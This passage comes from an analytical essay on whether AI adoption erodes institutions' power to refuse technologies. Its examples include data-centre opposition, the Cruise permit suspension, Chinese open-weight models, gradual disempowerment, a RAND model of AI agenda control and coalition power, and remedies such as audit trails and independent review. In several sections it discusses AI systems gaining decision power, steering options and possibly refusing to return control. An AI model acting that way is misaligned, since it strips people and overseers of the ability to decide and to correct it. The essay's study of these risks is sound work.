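The group's definitions matter more than that discrepancy. Its first report counts a project as blocked if the authorities deny a permit or the developer withdraws in response to local opposition, and as delayed if the developer is still seeking approval on a disrupted timetable. Researchers drew on local news, government filings, petitions and social media. Exponent (2025) notes that the researchers used language models as well as human analysts to compile the report.

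One Arizona project by the developer Tract made up $14 billion of the $18 billion blocked. Three months after withdrawing it, Tract announced a similar project nearby, with the mayor's support. In Virginia, DC Blox withdrew a proposal and returned with a smaller, single-storey building farther from people's homes. Both original projects count as blocked, but the refusals apparently moved one data centre and improved the other without reducing the total number.

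It is also hard to attribute the delays to opposition, as the group itself warns. Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, reports a forecast that 30 to 50 per cent of the projects due to open in 2026 would run late, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment. Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a total of $137 billion to $172 billion for January 2024 to May 2026, much lower than the $286 billion that Data Center Watch's figures add up to for 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 alone.

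Even by the lower estimate, communities still refuse expensive projects that powerful companies want. These refusals count against any broad claim that the spread of AI has left society unable to say no. They are weaker evidence about delegated review, because a resident who objects to noise or higher bills can vote against a data centre without relying on anyone's technical assessment.

### A driverless taxi permit in California

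The expansion of driverless taxis in San Francisco did depend on an official review. In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout the city at all hours. City officials had complained that the cars obstructed firefighters, but the state had the authority to decide.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then drove about 20 feet towards the kerb with her underneath. Three weeks later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said Cruise had shown officials video only up to the first stop, and that they had learned about the second movement from another agency. Cruise maintained it had shown them the full video.

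The department had standing from the start because it had issued the permits, but it needed information from outside the company. An accurate summary of an incomplete account would have left out the same 20 feet, whether a person or an AI had written it.

Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on the taxi business in December 2024. Waymo kept its permits and expanded. The refusal removed one operator and left the technology on the road, which is a reasonable result if the main problem was that operator's conduct.

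### Chinese models and the cost of removal

Software is less visible than data centres or taxis, and it can spread through an economy before anyone in government has considered refusing it. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models, which companies can download and run on their own computers. The chairs recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairs warned that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

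The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) bases the warning on a precedent, which it describes in the report's foreword. In 2012, a congressional committee called equipment from Huawei and ZTE a threat to American networks. Small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress eventually provided about $5 billion to replace it.

A model is easier to replace than a phone mast. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash, the delivery company, expected to need about six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system. That is a long time for a single component, but well short of the chairs' estimate of "years". Their estimate could still hold for the economy as a whole if thousands of companies had to find every copy and test a replacement. The chairs want the government to support American alternatives,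 so they have a reason to stress the danger of waiting.

Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese model developer and had not paid any. A model downloaded for free, like a login system that a coding agent writes itself, comes with no contract or invoice for anyone to approve. DoorDash did have an approval process, and had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. The federal government had no comparable step, and the chairs complain that much of the models' use is hard to track. A ban in federal contracts would create a veto point, but it could work only if contractors knew which models their software contained.

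### AI on the objectors' side

AI can also help people who want to refuse something. In November 2025 the Guardian reported on Objector, a British service that charges £45 to help people oppose planning applications. It uses generative AI to search an application for grounds to object, rates each as high, medium or low impact, and writes letters to the council and speeches for the planning committee. Its founders built it after spending hundreds of hours opposing a development near their home. They say it helps people who cannot afford a specialist lawyer.

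A tool like this saves objectors time and gives them information, but the information may be false. A planning lawyer told the newspaper that his firm had seen AI-written objections that cited nonexistent cases and appeal decisions. Councillors may believe such a citation, or they may spot the error and distrust even the accurate parts of the letter. The report shows that people can buy this help, but not that it leads councils to refuse more applications or worse ones.

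The American permitting law could make such tools more valuable. If opponents can sue only over issues they raised themselves, a small group that overlooks a problem in a thousand-page study cannot sue over it later. A language model could list possible problems in an afternoon. The group could then submit all of them as a precaution, and the agency would have to work through them before its deadline, perhaps also using a language model.

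AI helps opponents less with organising people, which is slow work. Bookbinder points out that environmental groups used the long NEPA process to organise and to inform the public. A chatbot can write a leaflet in a minute, but persuading neighbours to attend a meeting still takes weeks.

### Whether slow institutions stay slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, with its largest economic and social effects taking decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from diffusion. Methods can improve in months, but diffusion depends on how fast people, organisations and institutions adapt. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines arranged around steam engines. Where mistakes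 can kill people, regulation and the need for testing slow adoption further.

If this argument is right, society will have time to notice problems and respond. But it relies partly on slow institutions that have begun to use AI, so some of the delay may disappear. How much disappears depends on what makes each institution slow. If a drug needs eight years of trials and one year of review, cutting the review to a month still leaves a total of just over eight years, because AI cannot make patients' side effects appear sooner. Planning decisions and contract awards consist mostly of reading, writing and discussion, which AI could shorten far more.

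Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that institutions will also be slow to adopt AI. The FDA's experience is mixed evidence for this. Most of its staff were using Elsa within about a year of its launch, but the documented uses were mainly support tasks. Private adoption has sometimes been very fast where no regulator had to approve it, as with coding agents and DoorDash's 25 model families. That pattern fits the essay's view that safety rules slow diffusion, but it also means that adoption is least certain to be slow where nobody has a veto.

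Slow diffusion is also different from the power to refuse. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt a tool because its computers are old has not decided to refuse it, and may later buy a bad version. A town can exercise the power to refuse in one evening by banning data centres. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about the pace of change even if officials gradually became less able to judge the technologies that arrived.

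### Telling the causes apart

A convincing test would follow agencies that do the same job under the same law, with similar numbers of staff for each application, and compare those that adopt AI with those that do not. Planning offices within one state would be good candidates. Researchers would measure how many seriously flawed applications each group stopped, before and after the adoption, and estimate the effect of AI as

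(adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before).

Suppose two equal-sized groups of offices each stop 80 per cent of flawed applications. A new deadline then applies to both groups, and one adopts AI. The rate falls to 60 per cent in the group with AI and to 70 per cent in the other. Because the offices without AI also lost 10 points, the estimated effect of AI is a fall of 10 points, not the 20 suggested by comparing the adopters' rates before and after. Researchers should also record how many sound applications each group held up.

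By a standard formula, the test would need about 2,400 flawed applications, 600 in each group in each period, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that 10-point effect. If one application in ten is seriously flawed, finding that many would mean reviewing about 24,000. Similarities between files from the same office would raise the number needed. There are enough applications for building permits to run such a test, but not enough for reactor licences. Independent experts would also have to judge which applications were flawed without knowing which office had handled them or what it had decided.

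Agencies do not adopt AI at random. An office may buy it because its experienced staff are leaving, in which case its performance would have declined anyway. A state could reduce this problem by giving the tool first to offices chosen by lottery. Keeping AI out of the comparison group would be harder, because staff may use ChatGPT on their own and applicants may use AI to write to every office.

The causes may also interact. An office might cope with AI if it has plenty of time, and with a tight deadline if its staff read the files themselves, but miss many more flaws when it uses AI under a tight deadline. Comparing adopters with non-adopters under a single deadline would then show only part of the problem. Researchers would need to compare offices with and without AI, both under tight deadlines and with plenty of time.

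## How a veto point can be preserved or restored

If a test like this found that AI had weakened an office's reviews, the harm would depend partly on how easily the office could recover. The argument's last premise is that recovery is hard.

### When institutions no longer need people

The theory of gradual disempowerment is the broadest case for irreversibility. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through ordinary improvements in AI, without any system seizing power. People control institutions explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy, but institutions also serve people because they rely on them. A government, for example, needs clerks, soldiers and taxpayers, who can withhold their labor or taxes. As AI replaces human work, institutions rely less on people and have less reason to serve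 them. Losing influence in one area can also lead to losses in others, because whoever holds economic power can influence culture and politics.

The same reasoning applies to a single reviewer. A drug agency has to tolerate its toxicologist's objections if she is the only person who can judge animal studies. If a tool can write a passable assessment, the agency can manage without her, and objecting becomes riskier for her. She would lose standing even if she knew as much as before. This is an inference from the theory, and no known study has tested it.

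In a model by researchers at MIT, people who make an effort to learn also add to what everyone knows. An AI agent that gives good personal advice removes much of the reason to learn, so this shared knowledge shrinks. The model can also have a tipping point, because people must keep working to sustain shared knowledge. A moderately accurate agent can still leave society better off, but a very accurate one does more harm than good, so if the model is right, making the tools more accurate would not solve the problem.

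*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay, disputes the economic part of the argument on the grounds that people who own capital would still receive its income after wages disappeared, and governments could tax anything AI systems earned. In its view, a few people are more likely to end up with most of the power. That would still damage society's power to refuse, because residents could be unable to stop a data centre even if its shareholders were human.

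The essay also doubts that leaders would let themselves lose control if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them, and it says only a few countries and companies would need to cooperate. A contributor to an online discussion, *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, replies that current technical plans are necessary but not sufficient, and that national rivalry is easier to stir up than to control. They disagree mainly about how well people would coordinate, which is hard to know in advance.

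If reviewers gradually lose the ability to work without AI tools, regulators have time to respond, but only if somebody is measuring the decline. Neither the FDA nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is known to test how well its reviewers work without these tools.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegation alone does not establish a permanent loss, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. By that standard, the evidence from public agencies falls well short of showing permanent loss. The FDA, for example, changed the model underneath Elsa within a year of launching it.

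### The dispute among AI companies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be a loss, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned system might serve them better than they serve themselves. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies publicly disagreed on a related question.

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Its sources were people familiar with internal discussions. It also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse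 decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Neither named Anthropic.

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Castro reports that Amodei distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei said companies might have to slow or stop some uses, including AI that builds its successors without adequate human supervision. He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, saying they talked about human control without changing what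 they were building. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios, which published Mills's report, stood by it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) observed that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks, though Castro notes that Amodei pointed to essays and interviews where he had argued for democratic oversight.

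All three executives say that people should stay in control, and their companies all sell systems that automate more and more work. Amodei's distinction is clear enough for a car but much harder to apply in a regulator's office, where software can draft a pipeline rule or list a bid's weaknesses, and those tasks are also part of governing. None of the reported statements covers that case.

### A board of five

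In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, RAND researchers Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to make the loss measurable by building on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question whenever they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would lose that power without any one of its members. The three measures are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

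In the model, AI can reduce human influence in three ways. Fewer people may take part in decisions, which Moon and Boudreaux call human disenfranchisement. AI systems may gain decision-making power (AI enfranchisement) or determine which options reach the people who decide (AI agenda control).

Suppose a hospital board has five members and needs three votes to buy a diagnostic system. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems take over seats.

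| AI members | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

In this example there are always ten coalitions of three members, so the change shows only in who belongs to them. If people left and nobody replaced them, the other measures would change too. For instance, a board of three people that decides by majority has three coalitions of two, because any two members can approve a purchase.

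The table counts coalitions that can approve the system. Members can block it only if they leave fewer than three others to vote for it. With two AI members on the board, the three people can still refuse anything if they all agree, but with a third AI member, the two remaining people cannot. If the board required four votes for approval, those two could again block a purchase together. Moon and Boudreaux similarly recommend a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes decisions.

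Agenda control is harder to see. Suppose all five members are people again. Three prefer rejecting the system, then a trial on one ward, then full installation. The other two prefer a trial, then full installation, then rejection. If all three options are listed, rejection beats either alternative by three votes to two. But if an AI briefing presents only the trial and full installation, all five vote for the trial. The board still has its ten human coalitions, so a count based on the listed options would not detect the problem. Somebody on a real board would probably remember that it could say no, but a missing rival product, or a safety condition that nobody suggested, would be easier to overlook.

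The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. That coalition could be one AI system or a human dictator. It could also be all five members of a board that requires unanimity, in which case each member would have a veto. The end state is therefore alarming only if the coalition is small or has no people in it.

Moon and Boudreaux's result is mathematical and does not show that any institution is near the end state or how fast one might approach it. Applying it also requires knowing who is decisive in practice. A count based on formal rules would include an official who signs whatever the software recommends as a human member, even though that official's authority is only formal.

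In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how broad the system's authority is. A falling override rate could also mean that the tool has improved. Boudreaux also gives three reasons why a loss of human control might be permanent. AI systems in control might not give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing systems embedded in many institutions would be costly. The first applies only to the hypothetical case in which AI systems have already taken control. The other two could affect an ordinary agency much sooner, and the agency can address both.

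### Records and standing

Missing records have already made it harder for losing bidders to argue that an agency misused AI. An agency could protect challengers' standing by keeping the prompts and outputs and letting challengers see them. The Stimson Center's *Don’t Tread on Me* argues more generally that decisions involving AI are legitimate only if they are transparent enough to contest.

Regulators already require others to keep audit trails. Since 1997, the FDA has required drug companies that keep certain records electronically to maintain a time-stamped trail of every change. To protect confidential information in bid protests, GAO can issue a protective order that lets a protester's lawyers read a rival's bid without showing it to their client.

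Storing text costs little, but the staff time spent on searches and lawsuits costs more. Officials may also become less candid. If they expect an opponent to read every prompt, they might not ask a model what is wrong with their own agency's proposal, which is one of the most useful questions to ask it.

### Independent judgements

A reviewer who writes down a judgment before seeing the AI's can compare the two. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting, or asking for it. Together, they followed wrong suggestions less often than participants who immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation. Participants least liked the designs that helped most.

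The experiment's main comparison combined the three designs, so it does not isolate the effect of deciding first. In the 2026 trial with doctors, AI improved their decisions whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. The order may therefore matter less for accuracy than supporters of deciding first hope. But having reviewers write down their own view first would also let an agency count how often the tool changed their minds and check whether those changes were for the better.

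Fully checking every file would use up most of the time that AI saves. If a full check takes 30 minutes, 40 files would take 20 hours. An agency could instead choose four of the 40 at random, without telling reviewers in advance which ones. Checking those four would take two hours.

A second review also protects independence. Since 1957 American law has provided for an Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose outside experts examine reactor safety separately from the regulator's staff. A second AI model would be much cheaper than a second team, but it is a weak substitute because leading models share so many errors. A second team would offer more protection if it read the original documents instead of starting from the first team's summary.

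A committee of experts is expensive and can slow a project down. Executive Order 14300, which set the 18-month limit for reactor decisions, also directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reduce the committee to the minimum the law requires.

### Practice without the tool

Regular work without AI protects knowledge and gives early warning of deskilling. Airport X-ray machines occasionally add the image of a fake weapon to a real bag, and the screener learns at once whether they missed it. A licensing agency could run a similar test by adding applications with known flaws to its reviewers' files and having them assess some of these without the AI tool. If reviewers caught 48 of 60 such flaws without the tool, the agency could estimate their unaided detection rate at 80 per cent, give or take about 10 points. Repeating the test each year would reveal a large decline but probably not a small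 one.

Writing 60 realistic applications would take a lot of expert time, and an agency that reviews 20 reactor designs in a decade could not hide a fake one among them. It could plant errors in single chapters instead. It could also test reviewers with old applications whose flaws were discovered later, as long as the reviewers do not remember them.

Institutions can sometimes bring back a skill they have dropped. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and resumed teaching it in 2015, partly because an enemy could disable satellite navigation. The method is centuries old and is described in many textbooks. Judging a drug application depends more on experience that nobody has written down, so an agency that stopped doing it for as long might find the skill much harder to recover.

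### Waiting periods and expiry dates

A minimum waiting period gives people time to challenge a decision before it is final. In the European Union, a public buyer that has chosen a winner for a large contract generally has to wait at least ten days before signing, so that losing bidders can challenge the award while the buyer can still change it. When an AI system produces a draft rule or safety assessment, a similar pause would give staff and outsiders a chance to read it.

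A ten-day pause adds little to a drug review that lasts ten months, but it could double the time needed for a small purchase. A pause alone also doesn't ensure that anyone reads the files, because an official with too many would still have only a few minutes for each. An agency would also need to limit the number of files each reviewer handles, which means hiring more people or accepting a backlog.

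An approval with an expiry date lapses unless it is renewed. The holder has to apply again, and objectors get another opportunity to oppose it with better evidence. Leaded petrol had no such date, and American regulators did not begin to reduce the lead until about half a century after the 1926 report.

The European Union approves pesticide ingredients for limited periods, but an approval can be extended past its expiry date, as happened with the weedkiller glyphosate. Its approval was due to end in December 2022. The scientific review was late, so the European Commission extended the approval for a year. It then renewed the approval until 2033. The delay kept the product on sale, much as a missed deadline would have put a drug on sale under the 1938 Act.

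Renewals also add to an agency's workload. If it grants 100 ten-year approvals annually and every holder renews, it will have 100 renewals a year after a decade and 200 after two, on top of new applications. That would increase the pressure to let AI do the reviewing. Short approvals are also unsuitable for some technologies, such as nuclear reactors, because few investors would pay for one that might lose its licence after five years. Expiry dates make most sense where harm may build up slowly and the product is fairly easy to withdraw, as with software or a petrol additive.

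### A conference that changed its rules

Computer scientists have begun to rebuild a review system that AI has strained. The programme committee of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference, decides which research papers to accept. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, adds that works done almost entirely by AI, and as good as papers at major conferences, are becoming more common. Reviewers can therefore no longer treat a good paper as proof that its authors understand the subject.

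The experimental rules for 2027 limit each author to five submissions, which protects reviewers' time. Every submission needs a video of an author explaining the work, so at least one person has to know it well enough to present it. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, so poor work puts the authors' reputations at risk. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

These rules have drawbacks. They end STOC's 2026 practice of hiding authors' names from reviewers, which was meant to stop them favouring famous colleagues, and watching videos takes time. Other conferences have made different choices. ICLR, a machine learning conference, limited each author to 20 papers for 2027, but allowed only one from people who have never published at a major conference in the field, so its rule restricts newcomers most. AISTATS, which covers AI and statistics, forbids reviewers to delegate their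 judgement to a language model and requires every paper to state how its authors used AI.

It is too early to say whether STOC's rules work. The two previous editions each received about 800 submissions, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. The total doubled despite the limit on submissions per author, though it might have risen further without that limit.

The conference also has freedoms that a regulator lacks. Researchers whose paper it wrongly rejects can publish it elsewhere, and others can correct a mistaken paper after it appears. But only the FDA can give a company permission to sell a drug in the United States, and a company with six promising drugs can expect the agency to review all six.
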